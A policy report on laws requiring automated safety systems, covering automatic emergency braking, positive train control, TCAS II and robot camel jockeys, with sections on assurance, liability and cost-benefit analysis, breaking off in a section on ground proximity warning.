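# Laws that require automated safety systems: effects on assurance, liability and incentives

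## What it means to require an automated safety system

An automated safety system detects a danger and either acts on it or tells a person how to act. Most laws on automation govern what machines may do, such as whether a car may steer itself on a public road. A smaller group requires someone to install an automated safety system. Under such laws, US passenger trains carry equipment that stops them when the driver passes a stop signal, and airliners almost everywhere carry a computer that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. New cars in the United States will soon have to brake by themselves to avoid a collision.

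Laws have required automated safety systems since at least 1889, when the British Parliament made automatic continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains. These brakes work along the whole train and apply themselves if it comes apart. Parliament acted after part of an excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh in Ireland, killing about 80 people. The US Congress followed with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. Those early brakes responded to a physical break in the train, whereas most systems required today respond to a prediction, which can be wrong in two ways. The system may miss a real danger, or it may produce a false activation, which is an intervention or warning when there is no real danger.

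A *mandate* is a legal duty to install or use a system, which is called the *required system*. Most experience with modern mandates comes from four cases.

### The four cases

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a vehicle when its sensors predict a collision and the driver has not reacted. Congress ordered a rule on it in November 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued one in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. According to NHTSA's response to industry objections (NHTSA 2024), manufacturers must equip every new light vehicle with a system that works at speeds up to about 90 mph (145 km/h) when the obstacle is another vehicle and about 45 mph when it is a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the target. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. On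 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give them two more years. Its press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is still a proposal open to public comment. The rule also faces a court challenge, which the judges put on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

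Train protection is equipment that stops or slows a train whose driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. US law requires a form called positive train control (PTC). A computer on the locomotive continuously calculates the train's braking distance from its speed, its weight and the slope of the track. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer warns the driver, then applies the ordinary brakes, then if necessary the emergency brakes, and nobody can release the brakes until the train has stopped (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Positive train control system*, 2026). Congress passed the mandate in October 2008, about five weeks after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. It applies to the largest freight railways on main lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale, and to passenger operators on their main lines. The mandate covers 41 railways and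 57,536 route miles, according to *Positive Train Control (PTC)* by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety.

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System required on airliners, exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. It divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the two are closest. When that time runs short, the crew first hears a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft, and then a *resolution advisory*, which instructs them to make or avoid a vertical manoeuvre. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate to avoid conflicting instructions. Congress ordered the system in December 1987, after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) implemented the order through *Traffic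 Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), which required airlines to use the system on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. Because that rule was based on seats, it left out cargo aircraft. The FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003) based the requirement on weight instead and added cargo aircraft above 33,000 pounds. A worldwide requirement from the International Civil Aviation Organization also began in 2003.

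Robot jockeys fit the definition least well, because the statutes behind them ban child jockeys and do not require robots, though people often describe them as robot mandates. The robots are light machines that replaced small children as riders of racing camels in the Gulf states. They work the whip, and a person in a car beside the track controls them by radio. The UAE's *Federal Law Regulating Participation in Camel Racing* (2005) is four short articles long, bars riders under 18, and does not mention robots. Qatar's law of the same year prohibits importing, employing, training or involving children. An adult jockey would satisfy either statute. Qatar's emir reportedly also directed that robots should ride in every race by 2007, and the government paid for a factory to build them, as a committee of the International Labour Organization recorded in observations reproduced in CRIN's *QATAR*.

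| System | Who has the duty | Legal source | First deadline | Later deadline | Who or what makes the final move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Vehicle manufacturers | 2021 Act; FMVSS 127 (2024) | September 2029 | September 2031 (proposed) | The car brakes |
| PTC | Railways | 2008 Act | End of 2015 | End of 2018, then end of 2020 | The train brakes |
| TCAS II | Airlines | 1987 Act; FAA rule of 1989 | End of 1991 | End of 1993 | The pilots climb or descend |
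| Robot jockey | Anyone who races camels | UAE and Qatari bans on child riders (2005) | 2005 | None | A person steers by remote control |

### How a mandate differs from its neighbours

When a system is permitted but not required, the owner decides whether to install it. Many business jets carry TCAS II although no US rule requires it. The distinction is less clear when one country's mandate covers aircraft that also fly elsewhere. According to the FAA booklet on TCAS II, long-range airliners equipped to meet the US rule were soon flying in European and Asian airspace, where nobody yet required the system.

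A voluntary pledge can spread a technology almost as widely as a law. Carmakers made such a pledge on automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2016, and by November 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, could describe AEB as standard on almost all light vehicles. The federal safety standard on AEB, FMVSS 127, therefore adds little to the number of cars that have some form of it, but it does require a higher level of performance. A company that sells a car in breach of the standard faces a recall and civil penalties, while one that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment.

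Some laws instead require an organisation to keep a human in control. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right against certain decisions that a computer makes alone. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) compares the two approaches. Its examples include American railway safety legislation, which takes a person "out of the loop", or chain of decisions, and European data protection law, which puts one in. Jones argues that both approaches tend to backfire and leave the value that lawmakers wanted to protect more exposed than before, because people and machines depend on each other and can't simply be swapped. Five case studies are limited evidence for such a general claim, but people and machines do depend on each other in the automated systems that safety laws require. With PTC, the driver still drives and the signals still work, but the driver can no longer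 exceed a limit. TCAS II leaves even the final action to the crew, so its benefit depends on whether pilots follow its instructions.

Mandates also differ in what they require beyond installation. A law that requires only installation leaves open whether anyone must keep the system switched on. The 1987 Act required airlines to have TCAS II "installed and operated", but the control panel lets the crew put the unit on standby. FMVSS 127 forbids a manual switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

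### Assurance: how anyone knows that the system is safe enough

*Assurance* covers the tests, analyses, approvals and monitoring that give people reason to believe a system is safe enough. The form it takes depends first on how the rule describes the system.

A *performance standard* states what the system must achieve and leaves its design open. FMVSS 127 is almost purely a performance standard. NHTSA wrote that the rule does not dictate when or how hard the car brakes, only that it must not hit the test target. The rule does include some design requirements, since the warning must have both a sound and a visual signal, and the car must suppress its other audio while the warning sounds. The PTC mandate specifies even less about design. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* defines PTC as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from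 excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* notes that the 2008 law does not describe PTC in technical terms. Congress left the detail to the regulator, FRA, which in 2010 issued a rule that it presented as "regulatory guidance and performance standards".

A *design standard* prescribes how the system must be built, down to its logic or parts. The standard for TCAS II is of this kind, although its title is "Minimum Operational Performance Standards". Successive versions changed the collision avoidance algorithms and even the words the crew hears. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" became "Level off, level off" after some pilots had manoeuvred the wrong way. European policy required a specific numbered version of the software. Such detail is justified because two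 aircraft on a collision course may carry units from different makers, and their instructions have to be compatible within seconds. Railways have a milder version of this problem, because one company's locomotives run on another's tracks. The PTC statute requires the systems to work together but does not prescribe their design.

Assurance also depends on who does the checking, and when. Under *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that its product complies, and the regulator checks afterwards. American car safety rules work this way. NHTSA publishes the test, the manufacturer certifies the car, and NHTSA may later buy one and test it. Under *type approval*, which the European Union uses for cars, an authority approves a design before anyone may sell or use it. TCAS II went through a demanding form of advance approval, in which each equipment maker's design needed a separate certificate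 for each type and model of aircraft. The FAA warned Congress that finishing this within the Act's 18-month deadline would be extremely difficult. PTC also needs approval before railways may install it in regular service, though the statute lets the government authorise provisional operation so that railways can introduce it in phases.

Self-certification gets products to buyers sooner, but the regulator's checks find mistakes after the sale. Advance approval can catch mistakes earlier, but manufacturers have to wait for it. Under either method, passing the test is weaker evidence of how a system will perform in use than it appears. NHTSA accepts that real roads vary in ways that a safety standard cannot test efficiently, and it allows for this when it estimates the rule's benefits. Monitoring in service has to supply some of the missing evidence, which is why US railways must regularly report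 how often their positive train control (PTC) systems fail to start up.

### The law on who pays

When a required system fails, or when somebody dies for lack of one, the injured party may sue for *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. For example, an airline may be negligent if it trains its crews so poorly that one crew climbs when instructed to descend. Because the claim concerns conduct, it can be brought against an operator, a driver or a maintenance firm as well as a manufacturer.

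*Product liability* is a manufacturer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one item differs from its design, as when a radar sensor leaves the factory pointing slightly upwards. In a design defect, every item has the fault, as when the software in a whole model line misclassifies the shadow of a bridge as a stopped lorry. In a warning defect, the instructions or warnings are inadequate, as when the handbook omits that snow on the sensor disables the braking.

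A manufacturer sued over a mandated safety system may raise the *regulatory compliance defence*, the argument that it is not liable for a feature that binding rules required it to build that way. If the prescribed logic of TCAS II gives a bad instruction, the manufacturer can argue that no other logic was lawful. A carmaker whose AEB brakes too late can hardly argue the same, because FMVSS 127 left the timing to the company. It can only show that the car passed the test, and American courts generally treat compliance with a minimum standard as evidence of proper design, but not conclusive evidence. So choosing between a design standard, like the one for TCAS II, and a performance standard, like FMVSS 127, also affects the manufacturer's liability, whether or not the drafter intends it.

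*Preemption* is the US doctrine by which federal law displaces conflicting state law, including claims for damages. Suppose a passenger sues in state court, claiming that a train should have had a different protection system from the one federal regulators approved. The railway may argue that federal law bars the claim, and if the court agrees, no jury will consider whether the other system would have been safer.

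### Three questions for the drafter

The four cases bear on three questions, which would also face anyone drafting a law that required the use of AI.

A statutory deadline can cut short the inquiry into whether a safety system works, although one might expect lawmakers to want stronger evidence before compelling a purchase than before allowing it. When commenters asked the FAA in 1988 to wait for the results of airline trials of TCAS II, a collision avoidance system, the agency replied that no fundamental problem had appeared so far and that the Act allowed no later date. By contrast, NHTSA now cites test results as grounds for delaying FMVSS 127, its standard for automatic emergency braking. It adopted the standard knowing that it demanded more than most cars could do, and relied on its power to force technology forward, but tests of 2025 models at high speed and in poor light were disappointing.

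When a law requires an automated safety system, the buyer cannot decline it. Whoever pays for the equipment may not be the one who pays for its errors. If a car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the loss could fall on either driver, on an insurer or on the manufacturer.

A legal minimum can become a target, which leaves manufacturers less reason to improve. The carmakers' trade association told NHTSA that the vehicles in the agency's 2023 tests had been designed only to meet the 2016 pledge. Yet one of them, priced below the market average, avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, though the association said it did not do so on every run. The problem is worse with a design standard, because manufacturers can't adopt a better design until the rule is revised. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany when one crew flew against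 its TCAS II instruction, a situation that the system's logic then handled badly. The revised standard came out in June 2008.

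## Choosing what the law requires: robot jockeys in camel racing

A legislature that wants a machine to take over a dangerous job can write the law in three ways. It can require a device, as US law does with TCAS II on airliners. It can require a result, as FMVSS 127 does for automatic braking in cars. Or it can ban people from doing the job, so that anyone who still wants it done has to find a machine to do it.

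A drafter can require a device only if they already know which device works. Such a law is fairly simple to enforce, because an inspector can look for the equipment. A law that requires a result needs a test that stands in for the real danger. A ban on the human worker needs neither a proven device nor a test, and inspectors only have to look for a person where there should be none. But the drafter gives up control over what replaces the worker, and the ban works only if people would rather use the replacement than break the law. Gulf states have tried such a ban in camel racing, both with and without a machine available to replace the jockey.

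### The children who rode

Camels run faster under a lighter rider. As the prizes grew, owners chose ever smaller riders, and by the early 1990s the jockeys were commonly boys of five and six, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory*. Many came from Sudan, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and human rights groups said that traffickers had bought or kidnapped boys as young as four.

In April 2005 a representative of the US Embassy in Doha watched regional races in Qatar with more than 800 child jockeys. In one round two children fell. Their camels crossed the line without them, and a few minutes later an ambulance drove past carrying the children. Some of the jockeys were between four and six years old, went barefoot and said they had little to eat. A Sudanese imam told the embassy that the children got up at 4:30 to train, had to keep moving all day to avoid gaining weight, and that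 at least six died every year. The imam is the only source for the number of deaths.

Nobody had a reliable count of the children in camel racing. Scoop's *UNICEF Seeks Safe Return Of Child Camel Racers To Home Countries* reported that the UAE's interior ministry put the number there at roughly 3,000, about 2,800 of them under ten. Charities and a local observer told the US Embassy in Abu Dhabi (2005) that there were 5,000 to 9,000. Qatar's government later put the number in its country at 200 to 300, while the embassy's sources in Doha put it at more than 400. Any later claim about how many children left the sport depends on which of these estimates is used as the starting point.

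### A ban without a machine

The UAE first banned child jockeys in 1993. Nine years later the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the country had widely ignored the ban. The government then promised to enforce it from September 2002, with a minimum age of 15 and a minimum weight of 45 kg. Officials would take a rider's age from the passport. According to Gulf News' *Child jockey ban busters face fine, jail*, an owner who broke the rule faced a fine of Dh20,000 (about $5,400) for a first offence, a year's ban from racing for a second and prison after that. The minimum age rose to 16 in March 2005 (Dawn, *Age for camel jockeys raised to 16*, 2005). Two months later the interior ministry estimated that about 3,000 children were still in the sport.

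Weak enforcement explains part of this failure, and the sport's incentives probably explain much of the rest. Owners who obeyed the law had to race with 45 kg riders against rivals who might be using small children, so their camels were slower and they got nothing in return.

Both countries passed stricter laws in 2005. Qatar's came first. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Concluding observations* (2006) welcome the law and date it to 23 May. American pressure influenced the timing considerably. The US State Department ranks countries in tiers by their efforts against human trafficking, and Qatar risked falling to the lowest, Tier 3. On 5 May a Qatari minister told the American ambassador that the cabinet had decided on a ban, and promised to "completely solve" the problem. Until then the bill had stalled, partly because of disagreement over penalties and partly because prominent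 members of the ruling family supported the sport.

According to the labour committee's observations, reproduced by CRIN, anyone who breaks the final law faces three to ten years in prison and a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 rials (about $14,000 to $55,000), and a camel owner can also lose membership of the racing federation. The UAE's law of July 2005 provides for up to three years in prison, a fine of at least Dh50,000, or both, and doubles the punishment for a repeat offence.

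### From a $1 million prototype to a power drill

In 2002, before the ban, the engineer Elmutaz Bin Hamza and some friends at the Qatar Science Club started building a robot rider from used car remotes, battery packs, fibreglass and cordless drills, with the emir's encouragement. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the first prototype was heavy, fell off the camel and melted in 50°C heat. It also could not distinguish one remote control from another, which led to collisions on the track.

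Qatar then commissioned K-Team, a Swiss robotics company. Ten engineers, two biologists and a designer spent a year and $1 million on a robot called Kamel, and finished it in December 2004, according to Swissinfo's *Robots jockey for position in camel races*. Kamel looked like a small human, with two arms to work the reins and the whip. It weighed 25 kg with its saddle and cost about $5,000. K-Team's Alexandre Colot said that in a full race over 5 km it had finished ten seconds slower than the track record. The company planned to have 20 ready by October 2005, far too few for a sport with hundreds of riders.

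Colot expected owners to come round to the robot, Kamel, because Qatar required human jockeys to weigh at least 50 kg, twice the robot's weight. Once a ban on children took hold, owners could lawfully choose only a heavy adult or a lighter robot, so the minimum weight favoured the robot. When adults did ride, the races slowed down and lost spectators. A drafter who wants to move people from a human worker to a machine might look for a similar rule, since it gives them a competitive reason to obey the law.

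Kamel itself did not last. IEEE Spectrum's *Sand Biscuit* reports that K-Team had made it look human so that the camels would accept it, and that handlers sprayed the prototype with a perfume that camel trainers use. But The National's *28. Robot camel jockey* reports that the white faces of the early models frightened the camels, and that some people worried such a human figure might count as idolatry. Qatar's state-funded factory, the Raqbi Centre, was soon making 3.7 kg robots. By 2007 its latest model weighed less than 3.2 kg and stood less than a foot tall.

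The UAE took a similar path. It tested a prototype in April 2005 on the orders of its rulers, who wanted robots in use by the next season, according to Gulf News' *Robots to ride camels at races next season*. Private workshops later began making the robots. One of them, Bait Al Thiqa in Dubai, started as a camel trainer's sideline in remote-controlled toys and grew to 65 employees. The National's *Bait Al Thiqa* (2022) lists the firm's robots at Dh1,000 to Dh2,000 (about $270 to $545), roughly a tenth of Kamel's price or less. Workers assemble each robot in about an hour, using an adapted power drill to spin the whip.

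These devices automate very little. PRI (2014) described one in which the button of a keyless car remote worked the whip and a walkie-talkie carried the owner's voice to the camel. Some models also report the animal's speed and heart rate, but a person still decides when to strike and when to shout.

Because the law said only who must not ride, owners could replace Kamel, a 25 kg mannequin that cost $5,000, within a couple of years. If Qatar had written Kamel's features into its 2005 statute, owners would have had to keep using it or wait for an amendment. The cheaper robots also made compliance more likely. The president of Qatar's racing committee reckoned that a robot cost less than feeding and clothing a child jockey and paying his father.

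### Did the children stop riding?

Qatar appears to have enforced its ban on child jockeys. The government told the International Labour Organization that it had made unannounced inspections and knew of no violations. A government's report on itself is weak evidence, but the US Embassy in Doha (2009) also judged that Qatar "effectively enforced" the law and found no evidence of child trafficking into the country since the ban. The embassy had little reason to flatter Qatar, which the US State Department had placed in Tier 3, its lowest trafficking rating, the year before because of forced labour among adult migrants. The embassy's cable also criticised Qatar's monitoring of trafficking in general.

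The Emirati record is more mixed. In May 2005 the UAE and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, agreed to send the children home. By March 2006, when the repatriation programme ended, 1,076 had gone, according to Anti-Slavery International (2007), a British campaign group. That was little more than a third of the ministry's estimate of 3,000. Three years later the total was still about 1,100, and in *Backdated compensation ignores forgotten child camel jockeys* (2009) Anti-Slavery International asked the government to explain what had happened to the other 2,000 or so.

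The group feared that some of the missing riders were still working on camel farms or that traffickers had moved them into other forms of slavery. The explanation may be less alarming, since the figure of 3,000 was an estimate that the ministry itself planned to check, and some families may have left without registering. Nobody seems to have published the survey that could settle the matter. The US State Department's *Trafficking in Persons Report 2008* (2008) recorded no new reports of children trafficked into the UAE as jockeys during the previous year, which suggests that the trafficking of new riders had largely stopped but does not explain what happened to the missing ones.

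Children certainly raced again in February 2010, when riders under 18 took part in 12 races in one day at a festival at the Sweihan track in Abu Dhabi. Anti-Slavery International's *Ten year olds forced to risk lives racing camels in UAE* (2010) documented the event with photographs and interviews. Police looked on, and ambulance staff confirmed that several children had been hurt. Officials replied that these were "heritage" races, that the children were Emiratis over ten who had come with their parents, and that soft sand and a course of 3 km instead of 12 made the event safer. Anti-Slavery International doubted that all the children were Emirati, since many spoke South Asian languages and some said they had been racing since before the ban. Its evidence came only from this event, though children there spoke of riding in up to three races a year.

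The statute has no exception for heritage races, but officials made one in practice at a festival named after a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. A child among robot jockeys is much easier to spot than a 14-year-old with a passport showing an age of 15, but that is little help if the police regard the race as permitted. A drafter who wants to allow some human riders would do better to write the exception into the law, with its age limit, distance and medical cover, so that an inspector can tell a lawful race from an unlawful one.

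Adults still ride in some Emirati camel races, and on 27 October 2025 the Asian Youth Games in Bahrain held 500-metre camel sprints for 17 boys and 8 girls. Riders from the UAE won both gold medals in 45 seconds, an average of 40 km/h. Teenagers who ride openly for their national teams are in a very different position from a trafficked four-year-old, but a fall at that speed is dangerous for either. As written, the UAE's ban, which is still in force, would bar anyone under 18 from riding in the same race at home, but it does not mention races abroad.

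The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025) does not mention camel racing in its chapter on the UAE. This omission is consistent with an end to trafficking for the sport, but it is poor evidence on whether Emirati children ride, because a child who races with a parent's consent may not count as a trafficking victim.

### Nobody had to approve the robot

The bans required inspectors to verify only that no child was riding. The Emirati statute sets no requirements for the robot, and neither do the reported provisions of the Qatari one. The National's account of Bait Al Thiqa describes how the robots are made from Chinese parts and how customers choose colours and specifications, but it mentions no certificate or official test. The controls that did exist came from the rules of racing and the general law on cruelty to animals.

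This hardly mattered for some faults. A robot that fell off or responded to a rival's remote control could lose its owner the race, so owners had good reason to demand better robots, and makers supplied them. But owners had no such reason to object to a device that made the camel run faster by hurting it.

In January 2011 Dubai police arrested men who had been putting stun guns inside robot jockeys, after an undercover officer posed as a buyer. An ordinary robot cost Dh800 to Dh1,200, while one that gave electric shocks sold for up to Dh30,000, according to The National's *'Shock jockey' sellers arrested*. At that top price, buyers were paying at least 25 times as much for a feature that broke the rules. Police told Emirates 24|7 that the men made the shock robots to order and had sold them in several countries.

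The police said that offenders faced up to three months in prison, a fine of up to Dh50,000 and the loss of their camels. The first owner to stand trial, later that year, faced much less, because prosecutors charged him under a general article on cruelty to animals with a maximum fine of Dh1,000, according to Gulf News' *Man in dock for giving race camel electric jolts*. He pleaded not guilty. That fine was about the price of one ordinary robot, while a winning camel could sell for more than $1 million.

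Even the lawful robots may have been harder on the camels than child jockeys were. A former child jockey who had become a trainer told The Christian Science Monitor with approval that "the robots can hit harder". A short clause in the 2005 laws could have limited the force of the whip and banned electric shocks while leaving the rest of the design open. Drafters who ban people from a job should ask who else the replacement could hurt, and whether its buyers would care about that harm.

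A robot jockey protects a child by taking the child's place, so the child is safe even if the robot breaks down. Automatic braking in a car is different because the passengers are still in the car when it fails. The success of robot jockeys therefore does not show how reliable a protective machine must be or how to test it. It is also not evidence for handing decisions to a machine, because the camel's owner still makes them from a car.

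The case offers almost as little evidence on liability. Lawyers filed a class action in Miami against the UAE and its rulers, but it concerned the treatment of the children. The UAE also agreed with Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sudan and Mauritania to set up facilities where former jockeys could claim compensation for their injuries. In 2009 it extended payments totalling $1.43 million to 879 Bangladeshis who had gone home before the official programme began. No lawsuit over a defective robot jockey is widely known. The president of Qatar's racing committee said that "when a robot falls from a camel you just throw it out", which is one reason such lawsuits might be rare.

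## Deciding whether the system is worth requiring and ready

A law that makes people buy a safety system needs a cost-benefit analysis, because even a reliable system may cost far more than its benefits seem to justify, and the same money might prevent more deaths elsewhere. Few people would ask for such an analysis before a ban on child jockeys. A law requiring a purchase also needs evidence that the system works well enough in ordinary use, because a cheap system may still be unready.

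### The price of a prevented death

Regulators start by counting the people the system might have saved. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 1,798 people in the United States died in 2019 in crashes where a car or light truck ran into the vehicle ahead. Another 4,069 people died as pedestrians hit by the front of a car or light truck. NHTSA estimated that its standard, FMVSS 127, would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. That is only about 6% of the deaths, partly because about 90% of new vehicles already had some form of automatic emergency braking by 2022.

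To combine deaths and injuries in one number, analysts convert each injury into a fraction of a death:

*Equivalent lives saved = deaths prevented + (injuries prevented × value of preventing one injury ÷ value of preventing one death), with the term in brackets added up over every grade of injury*

*Cost per equivalent life saved = total cost ÷ equivalent lives saved*

The value of preventing a death is based mainly on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $119 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.9 million to prevent one expected death. NHTSA uses about that figure. Its estimates for FMVSS 127 convert as follows.

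| Severity | Prevented per year | Value of preventing one | Equivalent lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 20,538 | $66,071 | 114 |
| Moderate injury | 2,976 | $504,776 | 126 |
| Serious injury | 689 | $2,172,806 | 125 |
| Severe injury | 94 | $3,825,873 | 30 |
| Critical injury | 24 | $6,414,626 | 13 |
| Death | 362 | $11,937,313 | 362 |
| Total | | | 770 |

Buyers pay for the system at once, but its benefits arrive over the life of the car, so NHTSA discounts them. At 3% a year, the 770 equivalent lives fall to 638, and at 7% they fall to 517. The annual cost is $354 million, or about $23 per vehicle. That is $0.55 million per equivalent life at the 3% rate and $0.68 million at the 7% rate, both far below $11.9 million.

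The cost is the less reliable part of this estimate. NHTSA first assumed that better software alone would be enough. After carmakers and suppliers commented, it assumed that 5% of vehicles would also need a second sensor. Carmakers then petitioned the agency to reconsider, arguing that it had still not counted the full cost, and NHTSA refused in the Federal Register (2024). The disappointing tests of 2025 models at high speed and in poor light suggest that the carmakers may have been right. But the cost could rise 17-fold, to about $400 per vehicle, before it exceeded the benefits.

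A mandate's average cost per life saved can also hide a requirement that costs too much for what it adds, so anyone judging a proposal should ask for the cost of each added requirement as well as the total. NHTSA considered a stricter version of the rule that would also have required cars to brake for pedestrians while turning. It would have saved 38 to 46 more equivalent lives a year, but cars would have needed two extra cameras. The agency's figures imply that the total cost would have risen to about $2.4 billion, so each additional equivalent life would have cost roughly $45 million to $55 million. The average for the whole package would still have looked acceptable, at under $5 million per equivalent life. NHTSA rejected that version but kept the requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark, which raised the number of equivalent lives saved by 133 to 165 and increased the net benefit.

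### Train protection in the United States and Britain

The same calculation gave the opposite result for positive train control (PTC). *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), a review by Congress's auditor, GAO, lists estimates from the rail regulator, FRA, that put the cost of PTC at about 20 times the benefits from fewer accidents. Over 20 years, at a discount rate of 3%, PTC would cost $13.2 billion and bring $674 million in these benefits. At 7%, the figures were $9.5 billion and $440 million.

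Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, says such systems look like such poor value because they need equipment both along the track and on the trains, and because drivers already obey signals and speed limits so reliably that few accidents remain to prevent. FRA also expected efficiency gains, but Evans notes that these have been hard to establish.

Britain faced the choice earlier. In December 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. The inquiry recommended that British Rail install automatic train protection (ATP) on a large part of its network within five years (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004, *Evaluating train protection systems*). Like PTC, ATP supervises a train continuously, but it would not have prevented the Clapham crash, which resulted from a wiring fault in the signals.

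British Rail tested ATP on two lines and found it worked but cost too much. In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the costs of fitting it everywhere "far outweigh the benefits" (Hansard, 1995). The accidents that ATP could prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. Mawhinney said other safety spending would probably save more lives. Meanwhile, engineers were working on a cheaper device that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

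That device became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which checks a train's speed at particular places instead of continuously. Railtrack, the company that had taken over the tracks, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, for about 20% of the cost of ATP. If so, upgrading from TPWS to full ATP would cost about seven times as much per accident prevented as installing TPWS.

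The table compares the four estimates. Evans made the ones for ATP and TPWS, basing the ATP estimate on official documents. For the three rail systems, the cost per equivalent life is net of the damage and disruption avoided.

| System | Cost | Benefit for each unit of cost | Value set on a death | Cost per equivalent life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | $354 million a year | 17 to 22 | $11.9 million | $0.55 million to $0.68 million |
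| PTC | $13.2 billion over 20 years | 0.05 | $6.0 million | about $165 million |
| ATP (1994) | £482 million over 20 years | 0.12 | £0.78 million | about £14 million |
| TPWS (2002) | £550 million over 20 years | 0.18 | £1.25 million | about £11 million |

TPWS does not look like a fifth of the price of ATP in the table, because the two rows use different base years and only the ATP figures are discounted. Evans also thinks the 1994 estimate for ATP was too low. Although TPWS was cheaper, it also failed the test, and the government required it anyway.

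### Why lawmakers overrode the arithmetic

The government put the regulations on TPWS before Parliament on 10 August 1999, together with a cost-benefit assessment, according to Hansard (2000). Two years earlier, a train had passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and seven people had died. A worse crash on the same line, at Ladbroke Grove, killed 31 people in October 1999, too late to have prompted the regulations. In 2001 a joint inquiry into the two crashes called for a law requiring full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h, as Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported. The industry replied that with TPWS in place, speeding up a better system would cost £75 million for each life saved, and the government accepted that argument.

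US officials had considered PTC for years and rejected it as poor value. Congress required it after two crashes that it could have prevented, one at Graniteville, South Carolina, that killed nine people in 2005 and another at Chatsworth in 2008.

Evans attributes the political pressure to require safety devices to the way people assign blame. Once a device exists that would have stopped a crash, people can blame whoever declined to require it, especially if the victims were passengers who had done nothing wrong. But hardly anyone gets blamed for the deaths that the same money could have prevented elsewhere.

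British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a court held in 1949 that they may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Evans points out that the case concerned a miner's widow who had received £984, about £27,000 in 2009 money. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was nearly 60 times that amount, but the legal test had not changed. It was unclear whether the test required TPWS until a specific mandate settled the question.

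Supporters of such laws can argue that the standard calculation leaves out the events people fear. British Rail's analysts excluded catastrophes from their ATP calculations because they had no agreed way to count them. Riddington and colleagues tried to include them for the line from Paddington to Didcot, where the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes happened. They simulated 25 years of traffic 1,000 times. For each year, they drew a random number of accidents, then drew the severity of each from a distribution based on 480 accidents, most of which had hurt few people or none.

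ATP paid for itself in 48% of the simulation runs under the assumptions that Riddington and colleagues thought most likely. The average result was a gain of £10.8 million, but the median was a small loss, because a few runs with terrible crashes pulled the average up. The share of runs in which ATP paid for itself ranged from 10% to 67%, depending mostly on the discount rate and the value set on a life. The simulation is fair evidence that the decision on this line was closer than it had seemed. But the researchers picked the line after two fatal crashes on it, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

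Riddington and colleagues also argue that people care more about disasters, and about risks they cannot control, than about ordinary accidents. If that is right, a death on a train should count for more. But Evans reviews three British studies that found no reason to value a death in a large accident above one in a small accident. One of them found that people valued rail and road deaths about equally, even just after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

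For PTC, no plausible adjustment of this kind would close the gap. Congress would have had to value each death prevented at about $165 million for PTC to break even on safety alone, while FRA used $6 million. FRA wrote that Congress knew the benefits were small and had "in effect set its own value on PTC". That reading is generous, because Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, found that the hearings and committee reports on the 2008 law contained no analysis of the causes of the problem, of alternatives, or of costs and benefits.

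The strongest objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. From 2000 to 2009, collisions and derailments killed about 13 people a year on US railways, while accidents at level crossings, which the PTC mandate does not address, killed about 350. A weaker objection is that expensive protection raises fares and pushes passengers onto the roads, which are more dangerous. Evans and a colleague tested this for Britain and found that the effect on overall safety would be small.

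A legislature may act only after a crash, but the crash need not determine which system the law requires. Britain adopted TPWS because a minister had refused the full system, ATP, while engineers worked on a cheaper one. According to Evans, no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents happened between the installation of TPWS and early 2012. Congress could have asked for a similar comparison before it required PTC.

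### Ground proximity warning: required before it was reliable

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain. That month the FAA ordered airlines to fit large turbine-powered aircraft with a ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which warns pilots that they are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, call the crash a watershed for accident prevention.

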